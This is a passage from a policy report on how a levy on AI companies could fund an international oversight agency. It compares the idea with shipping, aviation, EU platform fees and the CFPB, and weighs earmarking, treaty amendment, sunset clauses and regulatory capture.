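Even if voters like an AI levy, their governments may refuse to send the money to an international agency. Curl points out that states already dislike mandatory contributions because they are recurring costs outside their direct control. A levy would give states even less control, because they would not negotiate the agency's income each year.

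### What a legislature gives up

Legislatures influence international agencies partly by threatening not to pay them. Under a 1994 US law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* (2009), the President may withhold 20% of the country's dues to a UN body unless it sets its budget by consensus and with enough attention to the largest contributors. On current dues to the UN's regular budget, that would be about $152 million a year. A recent House spending bill would cut assessed funding for the UN by $1.8 billion and provide nothing for the regular budget, according to the Congressional Record. Congress couldn't make such threats to an agency that billed companies directly.

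A finance ministry would also lose money it could spend on something else. In the earlier example of a $500 million agency, a country owed $110 million in ordinary dues but passed on $200 million under a shared national levy. If its AI industry doubled, the country would pass on $400 million, whether or not the agency had more work to do. The ministry might not mind if it had never planned to tax AI. But a government counting on an AI tax to replace lost taxes on wages would give up part of that revenue.

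The UN's critics and supporters have argued for decades about whether it should have its own income. At the end of 1995 members owed the UN almost $2.3 billion. A few weeks later the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, suggested levies on currency trading, fossil fuels or international travel, and said one advantage would be that the UN was no longer "under the daily financial will of the Member States". *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (Browne, 2002), a review for the US Congress, reports that opponents argued that only sovereign states may tax their citizens, and that a UN with its own income would be a step closer to a world government. It also reports that the United States and 77 other countries said they would consider only voluntary ways of raising money.

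National collection mostly answers the first objection, because each parliament would pass its own tax. It does little to answer the second, because a treaty that fixes the agency's share commits the money no matter who collects it.

States have been just as cautious about AI. The General Assembly asked for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) is about helping countries obtain computing power, data and skills, a cause more popular with most governments than inspecting AI companies.

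### The American restrictions on UN taxes

Congress responded to Boutros-Ghali, and to a later proposal for an internet tax, with three sets of restrictions.

| Law | American money affected | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid appropriations, from fiscal year 1997 | Voluntary contributions to the UN | No payment if the UN taxes any US person. The President must also certify, 15 days before a payment, that the UN is making no effort to do so |
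| United Nations Reform Act, 1999 | Repayment of old arrears | The government had to certify that no UN body had imposed a tax or fee on a US national, or had officially approved promoting one since October 1996 |
| State Department appropriations, 2001 | All American money for the UN | The UN may not spend it on making or enforcing any rule that authorises a UN body to tax "any aspect of the Internet" or international currency transactions |

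The first law's definition of a US person includes companies organised under American law, so it would cover American AI developers. But the law doesn't stop the United States from paying its assessed dues. Senators Bob Dole and Jesse Helms had proposed blocking those too, but Congress left that out. Browne found the restriction in every annual foreign aid act up to fiscal year 2002. The 1999 conditions applied only to a particular repayment.

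The 2001 law begins with the word "Hereafter", which normally makes a provision in an annual spending act permanent. It also covers assessed dues, but it restricts how the UN uses the money and doesn't forbid payment. The UN could in theory use other members' money to run an internet tax, but that would invite Congress to stop paying altogether.

Whether an AI levy would tax an "aspect of the Internet" depends on what it charges. A charge on tokens sold online might well count, while a charge on chips in a warehouse probably wouldn't. The laws refer to the UN and its specialised agencies, and in two cases to "affiliated" bodies, so an agency created by a separate treaty might not be covered. A shared national levy looks safest, because the US government would be taxing its own companies and no UN body would impose anything, though Congress could still object to the transfer.

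The internet proposal came from the UN Development Programme's 1999 *Human Development Report*, which suggested a "bit tax" on data, much like a tax on tokens. Someone who sent 100 emails, each with a long document, would have owed one cent. The report estimated that the tax would have raised $70 billion worldwide in 1996, more than that year's total development aid. The programme disowned the idea within days, and Congress banned it within months. The money was meant for internet access in poor countries, and almost nobody would have noticed the rate. The proposal failed anyway, perhaps because the total was enormous and an international body would have received it.

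The UN can't impose a tax without amending its Charter, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, can block an amendment, which also needs ratification by two-thirds of all UN members. A new AI treaty would avoid that veto, because it could grant the power to tax to the states that join. It still couldn't reach American companies in the United States without American cooperation.

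### The shipping fund

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has come closest to a direct international levy on a large industry. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16 for a Net-Zero Framework covering ships above 5,000 gross tonnage. Ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would have to buy "remedial units" at $100 or $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on how far they fell short. The payments would go into a new Net-Zero Fund without passing through national budgets. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

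The fund would reward ships that use very clean fuels, support research and infrastructure, and help developing countries with the transition. Member states were due to formally adopt the plan in October 2025. Before the meeting, two of President Trump's cabinet secretaries, Marco Rubio and Sean Duffy, threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on individual officials. The member states then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

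In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework completely. It survived the next session unchanged, but members could now propose amendments, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*. Much of the argument since then has been about the fund:

- The Democratic Republic of Congo, Ghana and Togo wanted a 25-member board with seats reserved for small islands and the least developed countries, as Ship & Bunker's *African Countries Push for Fair Representation in IMO Net-Zero Fund* reported.
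- Liberia proposed removing the fund and the remedial units, and relying on credits that ships trade with one another (PortNews' *Four rival IMO net-zero plans emerge*).
- Japan proposed replacing the fund with payments to approved projects, a plan covered in Ship & Bunker's *Japan's NZF Proposal Risks Climate Funding for Developing Countries*.
- Six Pacific island states insisted on keeping a dedicated fund and starting it together with the fuel rules, according to Ship & Bunker's *Pacific Nations Push for IMO Net-Zero Fund Over Multipliers* (2026).

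Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that while he was president "there will be no global taxes". In November the American delegation reportedly said it could accept shipping emissions rules starting in 2029, but only without a carbon tax or a central fund run by the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026), which relies on informal accounts of a closed meeting, reports that the delegation said the IMO "is not the World Bank". Several other delegations argued that mandatory contributions don't belong in the anti-pollution treaty that the IMO's Net-Zero Framework would amend (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)).

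The IMO did not vote on adopting its Net-Zero Framework at its meeting in early December. Members agreed to continue from a weaker text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). That text would let companies invest in projects to cut shipping emissions, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Talks resume in April 2027. The original framework is still formally under consideration, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks it is increasingly unlikely to be adopted in that form.

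Earmarking the revenue made some governments more willing to accept the framework and others less willing. Many poorer countries supported it partly because the fund would help them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* quotes a researcher, Tristan Smith, who attributes the original deal to its balance between helping the industry and helping low-income countries. In September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states still supported central pricing and collection. But the fund gave opponents another reason to refuse, and renaming it didn't help because they objected to the IMO collecting and redistributing money under any name.

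This is hard to separate from their objection to the carbon price. The United States and the oil producers would probably have opposed a high price on fuel even if all the revenue had gone to national treasuries. An AI levy for oversight alone would be much smaller. An agency that costs $400 million to $500 million a year would need between a fortieth and a twentieth of the shipping fund's expected revenue. It would spend the money on its own inspectors, which would answer the complaint about becoming a World Bank. If states also used the levy for development aid, they would gain supporters among poorer countries but revive the complaint.

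AI companies might also ask for something like the investment option, such as a discount on the levy for money they spend on their own safety research. Some of that research would be useful, but the companies would choose what to study, and the money wouldn't pay for outside inspectors.

### A ticket tax collected at home

France found a less contentious way to raise money for an international body. In July 2006 it added a solidarity levy to air tickets. Passengers paid €1 in economy and €10 in business and first class on flights within Europe, and €4 and €40 on longer flights. Much of the revenue went to Unitaid, which Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom founded that year. Unitaid is hosted by the World Health Organization and works to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to obtain.

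Other countries that adopted a ticket levy include Cameroon, Chile, the Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. South Korea set its charge at 1,000 won, about a dollar. Among Unitaid's other supporters, Norway drew on a tax on aviation emissions and Britain paid from its ordinary aid budget. The French levy raised around €160 million a year at first, and France has been by far Unitaid's largest contributor.

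No treaty obliged countries to take part. Each country controlled its own tax, including the rate, and could leave. Airlines disliked the levy, but the French charge applied to departing passengers whichever airline they used, so it didn't favour foreign carriers on the same route. The cause and the low rate presumably helped win public support. Yet Britain joined without a ticket levy, and most rich countries never adopted one. Governments seem to have cared more about the freedom to choose than about the earmark.

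That freedom also made the earmark weak. The French revenue went first to a national development fund, which supported other health programmes as well as Unitaid. Parliament later capped the fund's share at €210 million a year. In 2025 France stopped assigning the tax to the fund and started financing the fund through an ordinary budget vote. It also raised the tax sharply that year to bring in more money for the general budget. A national AI levy could easily lose its earmark in the same way.

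A newer group of countries, including France, Spain, Kenya and Barbados, is trying to repeat the approach. The eight countries agreed in 2025 to work towards levies on premium tickets and private jets, according to Rinnovabili's *Taxing AI and crypto could fund climate action, says Paris Agreement architect*. European airport and airline associations strongly opposed the plan. Laurence Tubiana, who co-chairs the task force behind it, has suggested taxing AI for climate purposes too, but she expects companies to consider moving their data centres and the United States to resist. Voluntary national levies would work less well for AI than for flights unless the main countries that host data centres joined, because a company can often train a model in another country, while a passenger leaving Paris has to depart from there.

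### Airlines that pay for crossing the Atlantic

Airlines have paid charges under an international agreement for decades in return for a service they need. Aircraft between Europe and North America often fly through airspace that Iceland manages, or that Denmark manages on behalf of Greenland. Few of those flights land there, so it would be unfair to make Icelandic and Danish taxpayers cover the cost of air traffic control, radio and weather reports. Under two 1956 agreements, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) administers, other governments agreed to share 95% of the approved costs, leaving Iceland and Denmark to bear 5%.

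The agreements divide the costs according to how many crossings each country's aircraft make. Governments originally paid much of the bill. Airlines now pay a charge for each crossing, which Britain collects for the scheme, and these payments reduce what governments owe.

Finance ministries had an obvious reason to accept the charge, because it replaced their own spending. Governments also approve the costs and adjust the charge to match them, so Iceland and Denmark don't build up money for other purposes. In the report's terms, this is closer to a supervisory fee than to an earmarked tax. The payments are reserved for one service, but the narrow purpose and the link to cost were probably the main reasons the charge was accepted.

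An AI treaty could copy the credit, counting companies' payments towards their country's dues. Suppose a country owes an agency $110 million and its companies pay $90 million in charges. The treasury would then owe only $20 million. Unlike under an ordinary direct levy, it would have a reason to help the agency collect, because it must make up whatever the companies don't pay.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one with WIPO's fees, because the payers in both cases want the service. Airlines want controllers to keep their aircraft apart, but an AI company may not want to be inspected at all.

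### What large platforms pay the European Commission

The European Union makes technology companies pay for supervision they would rather not have. Under Article 43 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay an annual fee to the European Commission, which checks how they handle illegal content and other risks. The Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the services roughly in proportion to their number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year, and the other providers cover any amount above that cap.

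Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three companies have 250 million, 150 million and 100 million users. Without a cap, they would pay €25 million, €15 million and €10 million. If the third company made a loss, its cap is zero, and the other two pay €31.25 million and €18.75 million, provided their profits are high enough.

Meta and TikTok went to court over their first fees, which the Commission set in 2023. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had many users and needed a lot of supervision. TikTok objected to how the Commission had counted users. Meta sued even though its fee was only about €11 million. That was roughly 0.05% of the $23 billion it had earned in 2022, so the fee was probably already at the cap.

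In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because of how the Commission had adopted the method for counting users. The court ruled that the method was too important to set out in decisions addressed to individual companies, and that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court didn't reject the idea of charging for supervision, and it left the fees in force for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

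Companies would have similar arguments about computing power, such as whether to count chips that are idle or rented to someone else, and whether an inspector must check the company's figures. States should settle such questions in the treaty or in rules that the governing body adopts, and decide which court hears disputes. Otherwise, the first large bill may be challenged in several national courts at once.

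The cap would need to change as well. At 0.05% of net income, companies would need combined profits of at least $800 billion to fund a $400 million agency. A developer could also train a very dangerous model while making a loss and pay nothing towards inspecting it. Computing power would be a fairer measure of the agency's work, although new companies would complain about paying before they earned anything.

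The EU didn't need the platforms' consent. The platforms pay because they want to do business in a large market that has courts and can fine them. The levy's narrow purpose limits what they can object to, and its low cap limits how much money is at stake. An international agency would have no market of its own, so it would depend on member states to deny access to companies that didn't pay.

### What AI companies might accept

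AI companies have shown more interest in voluntary funding and public money than in a compulsory charge for oversight. In 2023 Anthropic asked Congress to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology an extra $15 million in public money. The same year Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. Neither approach commits a company to pay a regulator every year.

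AI companies could afford to pay. Curl suggests that an international agency could charge the 45 or so companies able to build foundation models about $200,000 each for audits, which would raise roughly $9 million a year. He compares this with the $2.2 million that listed American companies spend on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial reporting law. But the audit fees would cover only about 2% of a $400 million annual budget. To fund the whole budget, the 45 companies would have to pay an average of almost $9 million each, and the largest would pay far more.

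The shipping industry offers a better reason to think companies might cooperate. Before the IMO's December meeting, 107 shipping organisations asked governments for a workable global framework because they feared a patchwork of regional and national rules. They asked for it even though many of them would have to pay. AI companies might similarly prefer one international levy to a token tax in one country, an electricity tax in another and separate inspections in both.

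AI companies would want an international levy to replace some national charges, which finance ministries would be reluctant to give up. A levy on top of national taxes would be easier for treasuries to accept but would give companies little reason to support it. A narrow compromise might leave general taxes on AI alone and replace only national inspection fees, with one payment and one inspection that every member of the agency recognises.

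## Does earmarking protect oversight from cuts, and does it make oversight harder to change?

Suppose states accept a levy and reserve its revenue for an international agency. A later government that dislikes the agency can try to cut its funding, abolish it or narrow its mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that members have given it. Members could forbid surprise inspections without touching the budget, or leave the agency's formal powers intact but not fund the staff to use them. An earmark directly protects only the money. It also helps keep the agency in existence, because somebody has to spend the revenue, but it doesn't stop members from changing the mandate so that the agency does only inconsequential work.

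### Binding a successor

A government that creates a tax can't be sure who will spend the revenue. In *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, Brett and Keen (2000) consider a "green" government that taxes pollution and may then lose office. Its successor might spend the money on things the green government thinks worthless. Earmarking prevents this, but also prevents anyone from moving the money to a better use. The green government earmarks if it worries more about its successor's spending than about losing that flexibility.

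An invented example shows when that happens. A levy raises $100 million for the next government to spend. If the present government stays in office, it can spend unreserved money where it does the most good, so it values that money at the full $100 million. If it loses, it values its successor's use of that money at only $50 million. It values money reserved for oversight at $80 million whoever wins, because some of it would do more good elsewhere.

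A government with a 40% chance of staying in office expects $70 million of value from unreserved money and $80 million from earmarked money, so it gains $10 million by earmarking. A government with an 80% chance expects $90 million from unreserved money, so it would lose $10 million by earmarking. This matches Brett and Keen's result that politically weak green governments are the most likely to earmark. They also find that an earmark lets such a government set a higher pollution tax, though still below the Pigouvian rate, which equals the harm the pollution causes. In the example, earmarking gives the weak government 80 cents of value from each dollar it raises instead of 70, so it has more reason to tax, but it still loses 20 cents of each dollar.

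This assumes that the successor keeps the earmark. Suppose a hostile successor would repeal it half the time. The weak government's expected value then falls from $80 million to $71 million, only slightly better than with no earmark. If the chance of repeal is above about 56%, the earmark is worse than having none, because it constrains the government that created it but seldom constrains its opponents.

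Ergas, in *New policies create a new politics*, describes Brett and Keen's model as a signalling model. Politicians who don't care about a cause gain nothing by earmarking money for it, so those who do earmark money show voters that they are sincere. This signal also fails if earmarks are easy to repeal, because an insincere politician could make the same promise and drop it after the election.

Real legislators may not think this far ahead. Novarro (2004), in *Do Policy-Makers Earmark to Constrain their Successors*, tested whether American Democrats passed more environmental earmarks before losing their majorities. Democrats who had a large majority and then lost it were less likely to pass one. Novarro checked whether stronger opposition in those years had stopped them and found no support for that explanation. A weakness of the test is that it uses actual defeats in place of expected ones,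 and a party with a large majority may not expect to lose it.

### Keeping a promise to taxpayers

Earmarking could also stop a government from abandoning a policy it has announced. A policy that was best when the government announced it may stop being best once people have acted on it, even if nobody's priorities have changed. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, Marsiliani and Renström (2000) study it in a two-period economy where a person elected by the majority sets taxes, public services and spending on pollution cleanup.

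Hirth, in a master's thesis, sets out how the temptation arises:

1. In the first period, households decide how much to invest in saving energy, for example by buying an efficient car. They can't undo the investment later.
2. Richer households want to spend more on other things in the first period, so they invest relatively little and use more energy in the second.
3. By then, energy use responds less to a tax than it would have before the investments. Most voters are poorer, so they tax energy heavily and share out the money.
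4. Richer households foresee the high tax and invest more in saving energy than is efficient.

The danger in this model is that the later tax will be too high. If the revenue must be spent on cleaning up pollution, a higher tax would pay for more cleanup than anyone needs, so the majority has a reason to keep the rate down. Marsiliani and Renström find that the earmark works only as a "partial commitment mechanism", because it can't fully reproduce the result of a binding promise.

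An AI levy creates a similar temptation. A government could promise a low rate, wait for companies to build data centres that they can't move, and then raise it. In the earlier example of oversight spending, the best budget was $400 million. If the government raised the levy's yield to $700 million, the extra $300 million would bring $300 million of benefits in the general budget but only about $258 million if spent on oversight. With an earmark, a government that ignored the cost to companies would therefore have slightly less reason to raise the rate, but it would still do so. An earmark might reassure companies somewhat, but a cap on the rate would reassure them more.

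Hirth doubts both the model's problem and its solution. If richer households could borrow, they might invest more in efficiency than poorer ones, and the majority would then want a lower energy tax later. He also asks why voters in the model can change the tax rate but not the earmark, when the same politicians decide both. If the earmark is easy to repeal, this commitment fails, as Brett and Keen's does, because a majority that wants the money for something else can change the earmark and raise the tax in the same bill.

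### When promises hold

Whether an earmark lasts therefore depends on what a later government would lose by repealing it. *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (Patashnik, 2000) examines this using US trust funds, which are federal accounts for money reserved for purposes such as pensions and highways. These funds accounted for about 37% of federal receipts and about 40% of federal spending in fiscal year 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service.

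Patashnik argues that trust fund commitments carry some weight even though Congress can repeal any law, but that they still leave today's politicians with real choices. Beneficiaries can say they are owed the money, which makes cuts awkward and often shelters a programme from ordinary budget control. But trust funds have been poor at saving real resources for later. He thinks these commitments work best when they make use of what politicians already want to do.

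The Highway Trust Fund is meant to be funded mainly by fuel taxes, but Congress gave it $70 billion of general revenue in 2015, according to *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Of the 13 dedicated funds that GAO studied closely, 11 received general revenue. Under a strong earmark, road spending would have fallen to match the fuel tax revenue, but Congress kept it up. The political promise to fund roads protected them better than the dedicated tax did, presumably because every member of Congress has voters who drive.

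AI oversight has no comparable group of supporters, since no legislator represents a large number of AI inspectors. Support in opinion polls may not be enough. Patashnik recounts that in 1980 Congress accepted President Carter's windfall profits tax on oil but refused to dedicate the revenue to an Energy Security Trust Fund, although a Harris poll had found 85% in favour of the idea. States and businesses that rely on the agency's findings might defend it more actively. For example, insurers could use its inspection reports to price their policies, and countries without their own experts could use them to decide which systems to allow.

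### Britain's Road Fund

Britain set up the Road Fund in 1921 to reserve motoring taxes for roads, but abandoned the arrangement within a generation. The Treasury had used earlier road money for its own purposes during the First World War and repaid some of it between 1919 and 1922, according to Commercial Motor, a trade magazine. Politicians had repeatedly pledged not to divert that money, but more people were coming to believe that it was wrong, and even unconstitutional, to reserve a tax for one purpose.

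By the mid-1920s the fund had a surplus. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, began moving the surplus into general revenue in 1926 (Eno Center for Transportation, 2015), without abolishing the fund. He called the idea that motorists' taxes belonged to the roads "an outrage upon the sovereignty of Parliament and upon common sense" (quoted in *Funding our Roads*, Wadsworth, 2015). The Finance Act of 1936 ended the earmark, and from April 1937 the fund received only grants that Parliament voted each year, a minister told the House of Commons in 1955 (Hansard, 1955). The fund's name also disappeared in 1955.

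Roads still received public money after the tax was no longer reserved for them, and drivers still had to pay the tax. Wadsworth estimates that by 2015 drivers were paying about four times as much in fuel and vehicle taxes as the government spent on roads. Companies that agree to an AI levy because it will pay for oversight may likewise still be paying it after the earmark ends.

The surplus seems to have been the fund's weak point. An AI agency with volatile revenue needs a reserve, but a large unspent balance looks like spare money to a finance minister. This is a reason to hold the reserve at the agency itself, where national treasuries can't take it, and to explain in advance how large it should be, so that members can tell prudent saving from excess.

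The same thing later happened without a surplus. In 2016 the Department for Transport guaranteed that all revenue from vehicle excise duty, an annual tax on vehicles, would go to a new National Roads Fund from 2020, "underpinned by legislation". *Tories 'have done a U-turn' on vow to ring-fence vehicle tax* (Lancefield, 2024) reported that by March 2024 the Treasury was saying the money went into the general pot. According to The London Economic, the Treasury maintained that the duty "is being reinvested" in roads, but a government that spends money on roads can say that of almost any tax.

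France's aviation levy, which helped fund Unitaid, lost its earmark in much the same way. In both countries, a later government could remove the earmark with an ordinary budget law, without having to cut the tax.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders and other financial companies, and gave it much stronger protection from cuts. The bureau's director decides how much it needs and requests that amount from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, instead of asking Congress for money each year. The Fed must pay the request from its "combined earnings", up to a legal cap. This is not a strong earmark, because no dedicated tax funds the bureau and the Fed's income doesn't set its budget, but it does show how well a regulator fares outside the annual budget process.

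Lenders challenged the arrangement as unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets the government spend money only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. The majority held that an appropriation only has to authorise spending from an identified source of public money for stated purposes, so Congress doesn't have to vote on the money every year.

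The ruling protected the arrangement from the courts but not from Congress. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on what the bureau could request from 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%, a reduction of 46%. Senators had first tried to cut it to zero, but the Senate's adviser on procedure found that this broke the rules for budget bills that can pass by simple majority. The need for more than a simple majority probably saved the bureau's funding from abolition.

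The next attack came from the bureau's own acting director, Russell Vought. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopted the argument that "combined earnings" means profits. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings to fund the bureau with, as Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* explains. Vought told a court that he therefore couldn't lawfully request any money. The same court had already barred him from carrying out mass layoffs, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB does an about face on its funding from Fed* (2026).

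Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December, calling it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, Fortune (2025) reported. She pointed out that the requests had gone smoothly since 2011, including in the years when the Fed was losing money (American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding*). On 9 January Vought asked for $145 million for one quarter (PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*), but said he still disagreed. In March a second judge, Edward Davila, ruled against the administration in a case three nonprofit groups had brought (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026).

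Some lawyers think the judges are wrong. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that "earnings" has to mean profits and that the broader reading creates its own constitutional problem. But the timing supports Jackson's view of the administration's motive, because the administration adopted its reading only after the Fed had funded the bureau through three years of losses.

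The bureau's funding survived much better than the Road Fund's, partly because employees and outside groups could go to court. An international agency may have no one who can defend its funding that way unless its treaty says who can sue and where. The treaty's drafters could also avoid two weaknesses in the American law. A levy on AI "earnings" would invite the same dispute, so the treaty should define the base as gross revenue or a physical quantity such as chip-hours. Payments should also arrive automatically, so that a hostile director can't cut off the agency's funding by not requesting it.

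Funding rules could do less about a director who accepts the money but opens no investigations, and the choice of director matters more there. Under the draft AI treaty described earlier, appointing or recalling the agency's head takes a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, or ten of its 15 members if all vote (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). This threshold makes it hard for a small group to install a director who would sabotage the agency, but it also makes such a director equally hard to remove.

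### The cost of success

An earmark that protects oversight funding from cuts may also keep funding work that no longer matters. An agency that spent most of its money measuring the computing power used in large training runs would have learned little about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the danger came from what AI agents did with their internet access. By the time members agreed to fund a different kind of monitoring, the new monitoring might also be out of date.

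Earmarking also creates groups with an interest in keeping it. Ergas points out that these groups can concentrate on defending a single tax instead of competing for a share of the general budget. In AI oversight, they could include the contractors who run a particular test and the officials trained to use it.

A broader objection, made by Watkins in *Precommitted Government Spending and Partisan Politics*, is that spending commitments permanently raise both spending and taxes when governments with different priorities each fear losing office. A treaty could have the same effect if some states locked in money for inspections and others, in return, locked in money for research or aid.

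Annual budget votes let members stop outdated work but also give them a regular chance to weaken the agency. A rough calculation can compare the two risks. Suppose the agency has a budget of 100 a year for six years, and a fifth of its useful work goes out of date each year unless members revise its tasks. Suppose also that each annual vote after the first year carries a 10% risk that members will permanently halve the budget.

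| Arrangement | Average useful spending per year |
|---|---|
| Annual votes on both money and tasks | 89 |
| Money and tasks both fixed for six years | 61 |
| Money fixed, tasks revised after three years | 81 |
| Money fixed, tasks revised every year | 100 |

Fixing everything is by far the worst arrangement. Annual votes would do as badly only if the risk of a cut were about 72% a year. If only 5% of the work went out of date each year, fixing everything would yield 88, almost the same as annual votes with a 10% risk of a cut. A road agency can probably function with tasks that go out of date at that rate, which may be why some of the best-known earmarks are for roads, but an AI agency probably can't.

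The 100 in the last row is too high, because members who can't cut the money can use the yearly revision to give the agency pointless tasks. A treaty could limit this by listing a few core powers, such as access to data centres, that only a formal amendment can remove. The governing body would decide everything else, including which systems to inspect and how.

Annual budgets are also less flexible than critics of earmarking tend to assume. McCleary observes that spending programmes are hard to stop once they start, however they are funded. An ordinary budget vote might therefore leave outdated oversight in place because nobody wants to reopen the argument.

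### Repealing a statute and amending a treaty

A legislative majority can usually end a domestic earmark. In Britain, this takes only an ordinary Act. In the United States, repeal normally needs both houses of Congress and the president, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. But Congress cut the consumer bureau's cap under budget rules that avoid the filibuster.

Amending a treaty is far slower. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, so members can end up under different rules. Some treaties avoid this by bringing an amendment into force for everyone once enough members have ratified it, but that can take decades. In 1999 the members of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, approved an amendment that would let the agency budget for two years at a time. The change poses little threat to national sovereignty, yet a quarter of a century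 later it was still well short of the required acceptance by two-thirds of members. If an AI treaty fixed the levy's rate in its main text, members might be stuck with a bad rate for just as long.

A treaty would protect the agency's money much better than a statute could, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. A state could still leave the treaty, as the United States has left other international bodies. American courts also apply a later statute over an earlier treaty, so Congress could stop collecting the levy, though this would put the United States in breach of the treaty. That would be riskier than repealing a domestic earmark, because other members could retaliate, but a determined government could still do it.

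The draft AI treaty makes the agency's tasks easy to update by allowing technical changes without a slow amendment process. If delay would create a security risk, the agency's head can immediately change the computing-power thresholds, the size of the chip clusters it covers or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council tries to reach consensus, but after 24 hours a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. The agency's budget, however, goes to a conference of all the parties that meets at least once a year, so its funding is exposed to frequent votes.

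### Should the earmark expire?

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless its supporters renew it. A review clause requires members to re-examine the arrangement, which continues unless they agree to change it. If members can't agree, the arrangement therefore ends under a sunset clause but continues under a review clause, even when both clauses require the same study and meeting.

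A levy with a sunset clause risks lapsing without anyone voting to abolish it. The taxes that financed Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste, expired at the end of 1995, and Congress didn't pass a law to bring any of them back until 2021. The programme carried on with money from the general budget, but an international agency has no general budget to draw on. If renewing the levy required consensus, any one member could end the agency's funding by refusing to agree.

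An expiry date doesn't always end a tax, either. *The broken bridge of public finance* gives the example of a "temporary" tax on telephone calls, which the United States introduced during the New Deal in the 1930s and did not repeal even part of until 2006. A finance ministry that has grown used to a tax will find reasons to renew it. A sunset clause therefore does little to protect companies that want a temporary levy, but it still puts the agency's funding at risk each time the levy comes up for renewal.

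A scheduled review suits the levy better. Every five years or so, members could compare the agency's costs with its revenue and adjust the rate. If they failed to agree, the old rate would continue, even if it was far too high. A ceiling on the agency's reserve, with any excess returned to members or companies, would limit the damage.

Expiry makes more sense for the agency's individual programmes. A testing method could lapse after two years unless the governing body renewed it, so its supporters would have to show that it still produced useful results. The agency would keep the money for newer methods. Core safety rules should not lapse, since a state that wanted to escape a limit on dangerous training could block its renewal and wait for it to expire.

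## Does an agency paid by a levy come to depend on the companies it oversees?

An agency whose budget governments can't easily cut may still have to please the companies that pay its levy. Economists call a regulator captured when it puts the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. Faivre and Cen list political capture among the limits of taxing AI, although they favour such a tax partly because it could fund oversight.

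Companies can use their payments to bargain for a lower rate, or offer to pay a higher rate in return for gentler treatment. They can also threaten to move to a country outside the treaty, which would end their payments. Even if they do neither, a fixed-rate levy ties the agency's income to the amount of AI activity, so the agency loses money whenever it restricts that activity.

### What a restriction would cost the agency

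Suppose companies together use 1,000 units of taxed computing a year and pay $400,000 on each, which gives the agency $400 million. The agency then decides that training has become too dangerous and orders every company to cut its taxed computing by 30%. If the levy rate stays the same, the agency's income also falls by 30%, to $280 million.

| Funding rule | Agency's income in the year after the order |
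|---|---|
| Fixed rate on computing used | $280 million |
| Fixed rate, but each company owes at least 85% of its previous bill | $340 million |
| Rate reset to raise an agreed budget | $400 million |
| Assessed contributions | $400 million, if states pay |

Resetting the rate would protect the agency's revenue but raise the charge on the remaining computing by 43%, to about $571,000 per unit. If the agency had instead shut down a single company with 30% of the taxed computing, a rival that used to owe $100 million would owe $143 million. The rival might still welcome losing a competitor, but it would have a new reason to complain about the agency's budget.

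The temptation to be lenient grows with the amount of taxed computing a decision would stop. Stopping one training run that uses 1% of the taxed computing would cost the agency $4 million, which it could probably absorb. An industry-wide limit could force it to dismiss staff. Inspectors on fixed salaries may hardly think about the lost revenue, but the directors who decide on such limits would, and they would probably be most tempted when the evidence of danger was unclear.

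Funding an agency from fines would create the opposite bias, because the agency would gain by finding violations. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that AI evaluators should not earn more either for a favourable result or for discovering more failures.

### Drug companies and the price of speed

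Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their new products. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a model for AI, because the companies bear the cost while a public agency decides whether the product is safe.

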